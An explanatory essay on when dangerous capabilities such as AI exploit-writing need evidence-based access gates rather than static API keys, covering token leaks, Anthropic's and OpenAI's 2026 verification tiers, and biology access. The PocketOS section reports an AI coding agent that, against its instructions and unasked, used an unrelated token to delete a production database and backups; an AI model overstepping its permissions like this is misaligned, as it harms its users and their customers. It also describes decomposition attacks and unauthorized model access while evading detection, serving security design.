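# When a powerful capability needs an evidence-based access gate and when a static token is enough

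## Tokens, gates and wrongful unlocks

Access control is the part of computer security that determines who may use a system and what they may do with it. Most of it relies on secrets. A developer who wants a program to use an online service signs up and receives a long string of characters called an API key (an API, or application programming interface, is the channel through which one program calls another). The program sends the key with every request, and the service checks it before answering. This is fast and inexpensive to run, and few people would want stronger protection for map tiles or weather data. But the same kind of key can also let someone delete a company's production database or use an AI model that writes working attacks on software. In 2026, two leading AI developers, Anthropic and OpenAI, put their models' most sensitive hacking abilities behind checks on who the user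 is and what the work is for.

A *capability* is something a system can do or allow that its *operator*, whoever runs the system, can lock or unlock for a given *applicant*. Writing those attacks and deleting that database are examples. The applicant may be a person, an organisation or an AI agent, which is a program built around an AI model that chooses its own steps towards a goal.

A *static token* is a long-lived secret, such as an API key or password, whose possession alone unlocks a capability until someone revokes it. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Jones and Hardt, 2012), an internet standard, defines the related bearer token by the same property, that whoever holds one can use it in any way that any other holder can. A bearer token need not be long-lived, and the sample in the standard expires after an hour.

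With an *evidence-based gate*, the operator unlocks the capability only after assessing evidence about the applicant, the purpose and the safeguards in place. In *continuous gating*, the operator keeps re-checking that evidence and narrows or withdraws access when it no longer holds. A gate usually ends with a credential too, but it differs from a static token in what the operator learned before issuing it.

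Either method can fail in two ways. A *wrongful unlock* gives access to an applicant who should not have it, whether through deception, theft or error. A *wrongful refusal* denies or delays access for an applicant who should have it. The operator has to decide who should have access, for instance that a security tester should be able to use attack code with a client's permission but not otherwise.

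### Authentication, authorisation and vetting

Discussions of access tend to conflate three questions. *Authentication* establishes who is making a request, *authorisation* determines what that party may do, and *vetting* determines whether that party should have the permission at all.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes the identity rules for federal agencies, defines authentication and authorisation without addressing whether granting access is wise. In NIST's *Glossary*, authentication is the process by which someone proves that they possess and control an authenticator, such as a password, that belongs to a particular account. Authorisation is a decision to grant access, typically automated and based on the subject's attributes.

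Identity proofing, the check on documents and faces that comes before an account exists, establishes who an applicant is but does not by itself vet them. *Digital Identity Guidelines* (Temoshok, Abruzzi and colleagues, 2025) lists its expected outcomes: the claimed identity belongs to one unique individual, the documents are genuine, the details are accurate, the applicant is their real owner, the applicant ends up enrolled, and the process catches fraudulent identities. A burglar with a valid passport would satisfy all of them. An earlier edition, which Kantara Initiative (2020) quotes, forbade using identity proofing to determine suitability or entitlement. NIST replaced that edition in 2025, but its *Identity Proofing Requirements* still treat the results as information that a separate service may use in its own authorisation decision.

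A workplace login doesn't assess whether someone should have access, but this gap is rarely noticeable because the employer has already vetted them. For example, when an engineer changes the rate at which a dam releases water, an action that Temoshok and colleagues say somebody must be accountable for, the login confirms the engineer's account and the account's role permits the change. The employer judged the engineer suitable for that role during hiring. A public AI service doesn't hire its users, so nobody vets them unless the operator does so when they apply.

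### One request, by key and by gate

Suppose a company has hired a security tester to break into its systems before criminals do, and the tester wants an AI model to write an exploit, which is code that uses a software flaw to break into a system.

With a static API key, the tester's firm opens an account by supplying contact details and a means of payment, then receives the key. When the tester sends a request, the service checks that the key is genuine and hasn't been revoked. The operator then knows that the sender has the key, but not whether the sender is the tester, a colleague or a thief. Google Cloud's *Why and when to use API keys* explains that an API key identifies the project making the call, and that identifying the person requires a separate authentication token. The service next checks that the key covers the requested model, which establishes only that the account is authorised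 to call it. None of these steps checks whether the sender is fit to have exploit code or whether the target's owner agreed to the test.

The operator then has only the text of the request to judge. The tester can write that the client has given permission, but anyone can invent such context. Exploit-writing is *dual-use*, meaning useful for both legitimate and harmful purposes, and Wybitul (2025), in *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma*, argues that dual-use requests cannot be handled by judging content alone. The same words can be harmless from one sender and dangerous from another, so wherever the operator draws the line, it will turn away some honest users and let some attackers through. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example of a request to find vulnerabilities in "my code", which may come from someone patching a program or from someone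 planning to attack it. Anthropic leans towards refusal for users it has not verified. They can have their own source code checked for flaws, but Anthropic's automated filters may interrupt work such as exploit validation, even for a tester with a real contract.

Under a gate such as Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, in its form since October 2026, the same request would require the tester's firm to apply, because exploit development is in a tier for organisations only. The person applying shows a government photo ID, and the firm gives its legal name, address and registration number. The operator then knows that a real person speaks for a real company, but not what either intends. The firm also provides proof of its trade, such as a testing accreditation, which is the first evidence that bears on vetting. The firm probably does such work for a living and has a reputation to lose,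 though the same proof would cover a dishonest employee. The firm also attests to certain security controls, including background checks and phishing-resistant logins. If the attestation is true, the access will be harder to steal, but the operator has only the firm's word for it.

Once the firm is approved, an administrator switches on access for chosen staff. Because the tester works for clients, the firm needs a further approval for that service. When the tester requests the exploit, the operator can connect the request to a known firm with a plausible reason for asking. But the operator still cannot tell whether the exploit is for the client's server or somebody else's, which is the most important fact. It has to rely on the firm's promises, the data it retains to watch for misuse, and its power to withdraw access afterwards. The gate makes it more likely that the person asking is honest,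 and makes that person easier to find if not.

### People, organisations and AI agents

A person is the easiest applicant to identify, because their face can be matched to an earlier record, and documents, employers and courts can all be linked to the same individual. But identifying someone doesn't show the operator what they intend to do. Someone applying alone also has little evidence to offer beyond who they are, which may be why Anthropic lets individuals apply for defensive work only.

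An organisation has a longer record of registrations, audits, accreditations and past clients than an individual does, some of which is hard to produce quickly. Anthropic asks small testing firms that lack the better-known credentials for a business registration at least a year old, presumably to deter people from setting up a company just to get access. But the requests come from an organisation's staff, up to 75 of them in Anthropic's tier for exploit development, and the operator learns rather little about each one from evidence about the firm.

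An operator has much less evidence about an AI agent than about a person. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) reports fundamental differences between the two. An agent has no body, and anyone who holds its model weights, the learned numbers that produce its behaviour, can copy them and run many instances at once. Hostile text can subvert its instructions. It has no legal personhood, so nobody can sue it. Even after verifying an agent's credential, an operator can't know what the agent will do, because the same model can respond differently to the same input. Many agents don't have their own credentials. The paper reports that 45.6% of organisations run agents on shared API keys, while only 21.9% treat them as independent identities.

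Most of what an operator can learn about an agent therefore concerns the person or firm behind it. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) describes a scheme that lets an outside service verify that it is dealing with an AI agent, that the agent acts for a specific human, and that it has the permissions its actions need. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) adds facts about the agent itself, such as its model, provider and version. This information covers authentication and authorisation, but the operator still has to vet the human.

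Even authorisation is hard to define here, because the user states a goal and the agent chooses how to reach it. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) describes an assistant that has to prepare a report from approved records. It can process the records locally or send them to an outside service. Permission to read the records does not cover sending them out, because the outside service sees their contents. Similarly, a tester's agent told to get into the client's server may find that the easiest route runs through someone else's machine.

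The standards are well behind. NIST's identity proofing guidelines cover only natural persons, and the wider set of guidelines does not explicitly address machine-to-machine authentication. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a NIST concept paper from February, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) were still asking what would count as strong authentication for an agent. They also left external agents from untrusted sources for a possible later stage, although a public AI service has to deal with such agents.

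### Between the key and the gate

Operators have more options than a bare key or a full gate. They can issue a *hardened token*, a credential with narrow scope, early expiry or a tie to one device, without assessing the applicant. They can also combine hardening with vetting. For its entry tier, which is for defensive work, Anthropic checks identity and currently accepts only API keys that expire within seven days. From 15 December 2026, it will accept no API keys for this tier.

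The checks also come in grades. NIST defines three levels of identity assurance above a baseline of no identity proofing, and suggests that operators split a service so that its less sensitive functions are available at a lower level. Wybitul proposes something similar for AI models, with no verification for harmless output, verification in proportion to risk for the grey zone, and refusal for clearly harmful requests. Anthropic drew comparable lines in an earlier version of its rules. Exploiting vulnerabilities was off by default but defenders could apply for it, while users could not apply to unlock ransomware development. An evidence-based gate suits capabilities in the middle category, which are too dangerous to unlock with a static token alone but useful enough that some people should have access.

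Companies that face similar risks can restrict access to quite different degrees. In April 2026, OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) announced that access would expand to thousands of verified individuals and hundreds of teams, with stronger verification for a more permissive model. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) contrasted this with Anthropic, which was then giving about 40 organisations access to Mythos Preview and considered the model too dangerous for wide release. Anthropic has since included later Mythos models in its verification programme, to which individuals can also apply.

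### Who bears the errors

The victims of a wrongful unlock are often people who had nothing to do with the request. NIST's *Digital Identity Risk Management* requires agencies to document everyone an intruder could hurt, including people who never use the service. It gives the example of an online service that controls a power plant, where an intruder could harm nearby residents' environment and cut off their electricity. With exploit code, the victims are the people who run the vulnerable software and those who depend on it.

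Wrongful refusals are easier to overlook because the harm consists of things that did not happen. In the second half of NIST's process, the agency weighs the risks that the identity check itself introduces. NIST's rules also require identity services to offer redress for failures and delays. In security work, a wrongful refusal can harm people other than the applicant. If the tester cannot test, the client's flaw may stay open, leaving the client's customers exposed to the next attacker who finds it. OpenAI acknowledges that restrictions meant to prevent harm have made good-faith work harder, and Anthropic warns that even approved users may be blocked from permitted tasks.

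If the evidence stays the same, a stricter threshold mostly trades wrongful unlocks for wrongful refusals. Better evidence can reduce both, but collecting it takes money, time and some of the applicant's privacy. That is too much to ask for access to map tiles, though few would hesitate to require it for the controls of a power plant. For cases in between, the operator needs to estimate the *break-even harm*, the expected harm per wrongful unlock above which a stronger check is worthwhile.

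## How static tokens fail and how far they can be repaired

A static token proves only possession, so a copy works as well as the original. A developer may paste the token into a file that later becomes public, or lend it for an afternoon to a colleague who keeps a copy. The owner still has the original, so nothing seems to be missing.

Two more weaknesses come from how people issue and manage tokens. A token is over-scoped when it permits more than its job requires, often because broad access was the easiest option. People also forget to revoke tokens, which then keep working after the job ends.

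### How often keys leak

The best current measurement of exposed keys comes from *Keys on Doormats* by Demir, Vekaria and colleagues (2026). They searched a September 2025 crawl of about 10 million popular websites for strings that looked like keys to 14 services, including Amazon's cloud, Stripe and OpenAI. They then tried the candidates with harmless requests, and the services accepted 1,748 of them, found across 9,804 websites. The keys were in code that every visitor's browser downloads, so anyone could get them without breaking in. They included keys to the cloud systems of a bank that regulators consider critical to global financial stability.

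That is about one website in a thousand, but an attacker can search every site, as the researchers did. The count is a minimum, because the scanner detected 557 types of credential but the team tested keys to only 14 services.

GitGuardian, a security vendor, reported 23.8 million secrets in code that people published on GitHub during 2024, up 25% in a year. *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (2026) cautions that this is a vendor's measurement and doesn't show that the keys worked. When Demir and colleagues tested keys from services whose keys have distinctive formats, 42% of the Stripe keys and 19% of the Amazon keys still worked. The others failed mostly because their owners had already revoked or replaced them.

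The working keys had been public for 12 months on average, and some for the full five years the team could look back. Only about 10% disappeared in the first month. Two weeks after the researchers emailed the owners, half of the exposed keys were gone from the web pages, but only 26% of the working keys had stopped working. Many owners had apparently deleted the key from the page but left it valid, so anyone with an archived copy of the page could still use it. Nearly six months after the warnings, 660 of the 1,175 keys that originally worked still did.

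Over-scoping makes each leak worse. The 119 GitHub tokens in the sample gave access to 9,720 code repositories, 4,270 of them private, with permission to change the code in every one. One token alone gave access to 3,496 repositories. One owner, who develops firmware for radio transmitters in drones and toys, assured the researchers that the exposed token could only read public code, but then checked and found that it had full access. A thief could have used it to tamper with the firmware that manufacturers around the world install.

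### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS, a small company that makes booking software for car rental firms, had also misjudged what one of its tokens could do. It kept its database with Railway, a cloud provider. On 24 April 2026, the coding agent Cursor, running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted that database, according to Hackread's *Cursor AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*.

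The most detailed account is *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, which the company's founder, Jer Crane, posted about a day later. The agent was doing a routine task in staging, the separate environment where developers test changes, when it ran into a credential that didn't match. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume, which is a virtual disk. It needed a token to do this and found one in a file unrelated to its task. PocketOS had created this token to add and remove web domains. The agent used it to send a single request, and Railway's system deleted the volume that held the live database, along with the backups stored with it. This took nine seconds. Nobody had asked for a deletion, and the agent's written instructions prohibited destructive commands unless the user requested them.

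The next morning, people arrived to collect their cars and the rental firms had no record of who they were. PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup, and Crane spent the day helping customers reconstruct bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails.

Railway's own account, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, confirms that the agent found a long-lived token on the user's machine and that Railway's API carried out the deletion as it would any authenticated request. Railway recovered the whole database from separate off-site disaster backups, but the rental firms spent a weekend without their records.

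Crane and Abdelwahab disagree on whether PocketOS could have used a safer token. Crane wrote that Railway's tokens could not be limited by operation, environment or resource, so each was effectively a master key. According to Abdelwahab, Railway did offer tokens limited to a single workspace, project or environment, but PocketOS's token covered the whole account. Abdelwahab concedes that Railway's process didn't make the choice obvious and that the easiest path gave more access than the work required.

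Both are probably partly right. The narrower tokens Abdelwahab lists restrict *where* a token works. The only system described as having granular permissions is a separate one for outside apps acting on a user's behalf. If PocketOS had confined its token to the live environment, where it presumably managed its customers' domains, the token might still have been able to delete the live database. PocketOS needed a token restricted by operation, which could manage domains and do nothing else.

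Any sensible gate would have approved PocketOS, even after more careful vetting, because it was a genuine customer with an ordinary reason to want a token. The wrongful unlock happened later, by mistake, when an agent picked up a permission that nobody had meant to give it. A narrower scope would have made the agent's request fail, and a confirmation step would have given a person the chance to stop it.

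### The route to Mythos Preview

In the same month, a far stricter access policy also seems to have failed. On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered too dangerous for wide release. The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* reports that 12 launch partners, including Anthropic, and about 40 other organisations had access. Two weeks after the announcement, Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a handful of people from a private online forum had been using the model since the day it was announced.

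Anthropic did not confirm that the outsiders got in. Its spokesperson said the company was "investigating a report claiming unauthorized access to Claude Mythos Preview" through a third-party vendor's environment, meaning systems that an outside contractor uses for its work with Anthropic. CBS News' *Anthropic investigating possible breach of its Mythos AI model* adds that the company had detected no breach beyond that environment.

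Everything else goes back to Bloomberg's report, which relied on one unnamed person and on documents it had seen. The evidence included screenshots and a live demonstration, so the access was probably real. How the group got it is less certain. *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (SiliconANGLE, 2026) relays that the group used the credentials of a member who worked for a contractor that evaluates Anthropic's models. The group then found the model by guessing its web address. *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the guess drew on knowledge of Anthropic's past practices, which had leaked in a breach at Mercor, an AI training company.

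The group reportedly avoided hacking tasks to avoid detection, and it still had access when the story broke. During the investigation, the news site VKTR noted that Anthropic had not confirmed how the group got in, whether Anthropic had cut off their access, or whether anyone had used the model's offensive abilities.

If the reports are accurate, the group got in through a contractor's environment, without deceiving Anthropic's process for selecting partners. The main remaining obstacle there was finding the address. An address that gives access to anyone who knows it works like a static token, and it is a very weak one if it follows a naming pattern.

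A random address would have been harder to guess, but people could still have shared it. The better remedy is to check every request at the model itself, whatever route it takes, to confirm that the account is approved for that model. A login issued for evaluating other models would then fail even at the right address. But it is unclear from the reports whether the contractor's staff had clearance for Mythos. If they did, the member's account would have passed this check, and the failure was that the member lent it to others.

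Approving an organisation also gives access to many people whom the operator never meets. David Lindner, chief information security officer of Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that thousands of people across the approved companies probably had access, which made a leak nearly inevitable. His number is a guess, but each partner adds more people, including contractors who do not appear on any list of partners.

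### Four inexpensive repairs

An operator can fix much of this without assessing anybody. The usual repairs are narrow scope, short expiry, binding and confirmation. The first three harden the token itself, while confirmation changes how the service handles a dangerous request.

Narrow scope limits what someone can do with a token they shouldn't have. It doesn't prevent leaks, but it would have stopped a domain token from giving access to PocketOS's database, and it would have limited what those GitHub tokens could reach. It works only if people choose it. Both PocketOS and the firmware developer believed their tokens were narrow, so the operator should make the narrow option the default and show clearly what each token permits. Scope is also of limited use when the permitted action is the dangerous one. A token that only lets its holder call one AI model is as narrow as it can be, but if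 that model writes exploits, the token still gives a thief the full dangerous capability.

Short expiry deals with forgotten tokens and most old leaks. If a seven-day key stays exposed for a year, it works for about 2% of that time. The key also stops working even if its owner never revokes it, and many owners didn't revoke theirs after the researchers warned them. Expiry can't stop a fast attack, though. Nine seconds was enough at PocketOS, where expiry would have helped only if the token had already lapsed when the agent found it. Programs that run unattended also need to get new tokens automatically, which requires a credential for requesting them, and that credential becomes the new secret to protect. A faulty build process that copies keys into a public web page may well copy each replacement too.

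Binding a token to a key held by one device makes a stolen copy useless on its own. In a common design, the device creates a linked pair of keys, registers the public key with the service, and keeps the private key, ideally in hardware that won't release it. Each time the device uses the token, it must also produce a signature with the private key, which the service checks against the public key. Someone who finds the token in a web page or a log can't produce that signature. For a workload (a program running on a server), the cloud platform can confirm which program is making a request and issue it a temporary credential, so no lasting key has to be stored in a file.

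Binding the token to a device would probably not have saved PocketOS, because the agent found the token on the user's own machine. Binding it to the program that managed the domains might have worked, if the agent could not run that program itself. In the Mythos case, binding the login to the contractor's computer would have stopped other forum members from using it on their own computers, but they could still have worked through the contractor's computer with the contractor's help.

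Requiring confirmation before irreversible actions catches mistakes by authorized users and their agents. Crane called for a confirmation that an agent cannot complete by itself, and suggested typing the volume's name or approving by text message or email. Typing the name is weak protection, since an agent that can send a deletion command can also type a name. The approval request has to reach a person through a channel that the agent doesn't control. This also stops a thief who has the token but not the owner's phone.

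The drawback is that overnight scripts can't wait for somebody to answer a message. A delay during which the action can be reversed suits them better, and Railway chose this. Its dashboard already kept deleted volumes for 48 hours, while its API erased them at once. On 1 May, Railway (2026) announced that deletions through the API would be reversible for 48 hours too. Crane had alerted the company within ten minutes of the deletion, so two days would have been ample. But an action can be reversed only while the operator still controls the result, and an AI company can't take back an exploit it has already sent to a user.

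Railway had several of these repairs in place before the deletion. Besides the reversible dashboard and the narrower tokens, Abdelwahab describes a connection for AI agents that uses short-lived tokens, limits the agent to projects the user selects and leaves no token on disk. None of these protections applied, because the agent used an old token on an older route that lacked them. An operator that introduces hardened tokens therefore has to close the routes that accept plain ones, and some access programmes for AI models now refuse static keys partly for this reason.

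### The enrolled applicant with bad intent

Suppose an operator adopts all four repairs for an AI model that writes exploits, but lets anyone with an email address and a payment card open an account. A criminal who signs up gets a token that covers only this model, expires within the hour and works only on the criminal's laptop. When the service requires confirmation of a risky request, the criminal confirms it and gets the exploit, even though every check has worked as designed.

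Repairs to static tokens make it more likely that whoever sends a request is the party that enrolled, acting deliberately and within the permission it received. If the operator learned nothing about that party at enrolment, it can be more certain that it is dealing with the same party, but it still doesn't know who that is. It can revoke the token once it notices misuse, but by then it may have given a criminal an exploit, and the criminal can open another account with a different address.

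The same limit applies to an employee who misuses an approved organisation's access, because that employee has a valid login on a registered computer. A second approver could help if they understand the request well enough to object, but they would then be making a small assessment of purpose, which the token itself does not do.

An operator should ask which failure worries it most. A company protecting its own database from leaks and its own agents can get most of what it needs from hardened tokens, because it vetted its staff when it hired them. An AI developer that offers exploit-writing to the public has to learn something about its users before giving them access.

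### When a plain static token is enough

A plain static token is the right choice when the operator would accept almost anyone as a user and a stranger with the key could do little damage, or only damage that is easy to reverse. Examples include a key for map tiles with a fixed spending limit, a key that only reads public data, and a key for a test system with no real records. Some services issue keys that are meant to be public, which is why Demir and colleagues criticise an earlier survey for not separating them from private keys. In these cases, a gate would turn away or delay legitimate users and protect almost nothing.

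An operator can test a key by imagining it on a public web page for a year, roughly the average exposure in the crawl. If the worst result is a capped bill and a morning spent replacing the key, a static token is enough. The test has to consider what the key actually permits rather than its intended purpose, because the PocketOS token would have passed if judged by its purpose.

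## What an evidence-based gate checks

An API key for a model that writes working exploits would fail that test, so Anthropic and OpenAI collect up to seven kinds of evidence about applicants in their 2026 access programmes. They ask who the applicant is, which organisation they act for, whether they can do the work competently, what they want the capability for, whether they have permission to use it on a given target, how well they protect their own systems, and what conditions they will accept. Each check is meant to prevent a different kind of wrongful access. An identity check may catch somebody using a stolen passport, but it won't stop a genuine tester from attacking a company they have no permission to test.

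### Anthropic's three tiers

Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program had one level of access until October 2026, when Anthropic split it into three tiers. In each tier, Anthropic relaxes only the filters that block security work and keeps those for other fields, such as biology. The middle tier is named after red teams, which attack an organisation's systems with its permission, as a real intruder would, to find weaknesses first.

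| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted work | Security operations, incident response, malware analysis, detection engineering, confirming and ranking vulnerabilities | Authorised penetration testing and red teaming, imitating known attackers, building offensive tools and exploits | Authorised testing of critical infrastructure, research into the highest-severity techniques |
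| Who may apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations only | Organisations only |
| Evidence required | Identity check, with business details for organisations; description of the security work; attestation of basic login and key controls | Identity and business check; proof of a security programme or a testing trade; attestation of stricter controls | Identity and business check; proof of authority to test such systems; account of the work that Red Team Access doesn't allow; attestation of the strictest controls |
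| User limit | None by default; an individual's approval covers that person only | 75 | 25 |
| Target review time | Two days | Two weeks, currently longer because of demand | None; Anthropic reviews each case with the US government |

Most organisations don't need the top tier. Running a power grid doesn't by itself qualify a company for Specialized Access, and Anthropic considers Defense Access suitable for most operators of critical infrastructure. An organisation that applies for a higher tier gets access to a lower tier it already qualifies for during the review. Anthropic can therefore ask for little evidence where the capability is milder, and keep its slowest reviews for the few teams that test flight systems or transfers between banks. It prohibits extortion, election interference, denial-of-service attacks (flooding a system until it stops working), physical damage and the mass destruction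 of data in every tier.

### Identity and affiliation

An identity check is meant to stop impostors and people who come back after a ban. A banned criminal can easily get a new email address but will find it harder to produce a new passport each time. Anthropic accepts only original, physical, government-issued photo ID, refuses scans, photocopies and digital IDs, and may also ask for a live selfie. Someone who has only a picture of another person's passport should fail the check.

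OpenAI uses the same outside company, Persona, to check individuals who want access to its hacking tools. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* describes a government ID check, bank-style know-your-customer checks, and other signals such as the health of the applicant's device. OpenAI once found a technical issue in its verification, removed access from the affected individual accounts and invited their owners to reapply. It didn't describe the fault, so it is unclear whether anyone unsuitable had gained access.

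Affiliation checks are meant to stop real people who falsely claim to represent a company, or who apply in its name without its knowledge. Anthropic requires the application to come from someone who already administers the organisation's account, and the name on the evidence has to match the organisation. It prefers evidence it can look up independently, such as an entry in a public registry or a certification body's directory. A LinkedIn profile or a screenshot usually isn't enough, presumably because the applicant controls what it shows.

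### Competence, purpose and permission

A company can be real and still exist mainly to obtain access. Requiring evidence of competence makes such a front harder to set up, because the applicant needs a history of doing the work. It also reduces the risk that an honest but unskilled tester will break something.

For Red Team Access, an established testing firm can qualify with one strong proof in its own name. This might be a testing accreditation, full membership of FIRST (an international association of incident response teams), or recent credit for a flaw listed in CVE, the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. A small firm without any of these has to combine weaker proofs, including offensive security certificates held by at least two testers, and a redacted report, contract or client reference from the past year.

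An in-house red team must show that its employer runs a serious security programme, for instance with a current ISO/IEC 27001 certificate or a paid bug bounty scheme that has run for at least 12 months. The team must also name its leader, give its approximate size, and show its competence with certificates, published work or a redacted test report. A skilled criminal could hold some of the same certificates, so evidence of competence can support an applicant's stated purpose but can't prove it.

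Purpose is the hardest of these to check, because it depends on what the applicant intends. Anthropic asks for a description of the work and looks at the circumstances around it. Its October guidance lists the organisation's main business and ultimate customers as factors, and Anthropic is more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers. It also considers whether someone could compel the organisation to hand over its access. If so, a government could force a wrongful unlock even when the applicant is honest.

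OpenAI also considers how much the applicant could strengthen cybersecurity more widely, a factor that has little to do with danger. Two equally trustworthy applicants might therefore get different decisions.

A tester with an honest purpose still needs permission to attack a particular system. Anthropic asks in-house and government red teams to confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. Teams make this general promise at the start, and the published procedure doesn't require them to send Anthropic the permission for each test. The promise should stop a careless team from testing systems without authorization, but a dishonest team can make the promise and break it.

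An operator can avoid part of this problem by keeping the capability and giving out only its results. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that the risk is greatest when users have direct access to a model, because they can try to steer it towards harm. Anthropic's scanning service, Claude Security, runs Mythos 5 on a customer's code and returns a list of flaws with suggested fixes, but the customer can't prompt the model during the scan. The Cyber Verification Program applies the same idea to testing firms. A firm approved to serve clients uses the model on their behalf and gives them finished work that its staff have reviewed. Anthropic doesn't yet accept applications for products that would let a firm's customers prompt the model.

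### The applicant's security and the terms of entry

Once an operator has approved an organisation, a thief can steal that organisation's access instead of deceiving the operator. For Red Team Access, Anthropic therefore asks applicants to attest to phishing-resistant logins, company-domain accounts, devices that the organisation controls, and limits on where its network can send data. Specialized Access adds single sign-on, which puts staff logins under central control, and managed devices with malware protection. Both tiers also require background checks, because an employee could misuse a valid login.

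The conditions of entry mostly concern what happens after approval. Anthropic normally requires participants to let it retain their data to look for misuse, although some exempt organisations can avoid this for internal work. Only members of the team named in the application may use the two higher tiers. Every administrator of the organisation's account also takes up one of the 75 or 25 places. If the organisation exceeds its limit, all its workspaces (sections of the account with their own members and settings) lose access until it is back under. This gives the organisation a reason to keep its list short.

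OpenAI relies more on a contract. Its *Kërko akses të besuar për sigurinë kibernetike*, an Albanian version of the application page with the contract in English, makes a customer responsible for everything that happens under its approved credentials. The customer must report suspected misuse immediately and compensate OpenAI for third-party claims if someone uses those credentials in violation of the terms. The usual limits on the customer's liability don't apply. False information on the form is a material breach.

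A criminal with a false identity would readily sign all of this, but a real company with money to lose has good reason to stop its staff from sharing a login. OpenAI can also suspend access without first proving a crime. OpenAI's *Request Daybreak Access* says that its entry requirements won't prevent all misuse and describes them as an addition to the company's other safeguards.

### OpenAI's Blue and Red tiers

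OpenAI now runs Trusted Access for Cyber under the name Daybreak. In August, OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) introduced two tiers that resemble Anthropic's lower two. Daybreak Blue is for defensive work and accepts both individuals and organisations. Daybreak Red is for exploit development and other advanced testing, and individuals cannot apply for it.

OpenAI measured how much each tier unlocks with an internal test of advanced requests, such as building a chain of exploits or bypassing a login. Its general model at the time, GPT-5.6 Sol, completed 1.5% of them with ordinary safeguards and 2.0% with Blue access. GPT-5.6-Cyber, the specialised model available through Red, completed 95.0%. Blue removes filters that obstruct everyday defensive work but barely affects the most dangerous requests, so a criminal who tricked OpenAI into granting Blue would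 gain much less than one who obtained Red. It therefore makes sense for OpenAI to demand more evidence for Red.

OpenAI now keeps the standard safeguards on its GPT-6.2 models for Blue users and requires a separate approval, on top of Red, for GPT-6 Cyber. Even after approval, access is off until an administrator enables it for particular people or projects. Users of OpenAI's coding app then have to switch it on before making a request.

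OpenAI treats client work differently from Anthropic. It allows participants to test other people's systems with the owners' explicit authorisation, but bars them from extending Daybreak to customers or outside users. It directs firms that want to do that to a separate partner programme.

OpenAI is also less specific about evidence. It may ask about an organisation's security capabilities, its planned work and "verification or trust information", whereas Anthropic lists each acceptable document. Wybitul favours publishing the requirements so that users can obtain the necessary credentials in advance. A published list also helps dishonest applicants prepare, which is another reason to prefer evidence from registries they can't edit.

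### A gate for biology

In April 2026, OpenAI released GPT-Rosalind, a model for biology and drug research, to approved enterprise customers in the United States. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026), eligible organisations worldwide have been able to apply since September. OpenAI judges applicants on beneficial use, strong governance and safety oversight, and controlled access.

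OpenAI's *Request access*, the application form from the model's preview period, required applicants to be doing legitimate research with a clear public benefit. Each applicant also needed a process for reporting misconduct, controls against misuse by insiders, and one named person accountable for safety. It had to limit access to people with a defined need and withdraw that access promptly. The person who submitted the form then went through a government ID check.

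In biology, the operator has to rely more on the institution around the researcher than in the cybersecurity programmes, including on whether colleagues would notice and report something suspicious. This is probably because a server owner can consent to a test, but nobody can give a researcher permission to create a pathogen that might infect strangers.

GPT-Rosalind also has two tiers. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* describes Discovery as the tier for everyday work, such as reviewing literature, analysing data and planning experiments, and Research as the tier for frontier biology. Each has its own safeguards, and an organisation with Discovery needs another review to move up to Research. OpenAI monitors Discovery users more strictly, even though their model is less advanced. It seems to accept the evidence from the more demanding Research review in place of some supervision.

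The application procedure also makes it harder for one employee to get access in the organisation's name. Any verified member with authority to represent the organisation can apply, but a verified owner or administrator has to accept the terms and authorise activation. A university lab can't rely on another department's approval just because both use the same email domain.

OpenAI has a lighter gate for biologists who use its general models. *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* requires applicants to prove their identity, their affiliation and their authority to apply, and their research purpose has to fit the institution's mission. Reviewers can check that fit against public information. For example, a vaccine institute has an obvious reason to ask about viruses, but an advertising agency would have to explain why it was asking. Customers also agree to report suspected misuse or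 unauthorised access within 24 hours.

### Verification by category of knowledge

These programmes grant approval to an organisation, account or project. Wybitul proposes tying approval to the knowledge in each answer. The operator would define risk categories, such as advanced virology, and publish the verification needed for each. Software would classify the model's output and check whether the user held the right verification. In one of Wybitul's examples, a question about the proteins on a virus's surface falls into a high-risk category that requires a biosafety certification.

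The proposal is partly meant to counter decomposition attacks, in which someone breaks a forbidden question into a series of ordinary technical ones. Each looks harmless alone, and a model that refused them all would be of little use to biologists. With access tied to categories, the system would stop an unverified user as soon as an answer required advanced virology, but let a verified virologist continue.

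Wybitul describes two ways to classify the answers. The simpler one adds a separate filter that reads the model's output. But the filter has to be fast, and if that makes it less capable than the model it checks, some dangerous text may get past it.

The more speculative option builds the check into the model. During training, a technique called gradient routing would let virology examples change only a small part of the network, called an "expert module", so that specialist knowledge would collect there. The model would also learn to open a gate to that module whenever it needed the knowledge. Software outside the model would monitor the gate and halt the answer if it opened for a user without the right credentials. Researchers have had promising results with gradient routing in smaller models, but nobody had tested this design in a large one when Wybitul wrote. The developer would also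 have to choose the categories of knowledge before the initial training.

Wybitul suggests starting with just two levels. Most content would need no verification. Advanced bioengineering, chemical synthesis and advanced cybersecurity would need confirmation from the user's institution. A third party would obtain this by checking an organisational email address and contacting an authorised representative. When the classification was uncertain, the system would answer and log the exchange for review.

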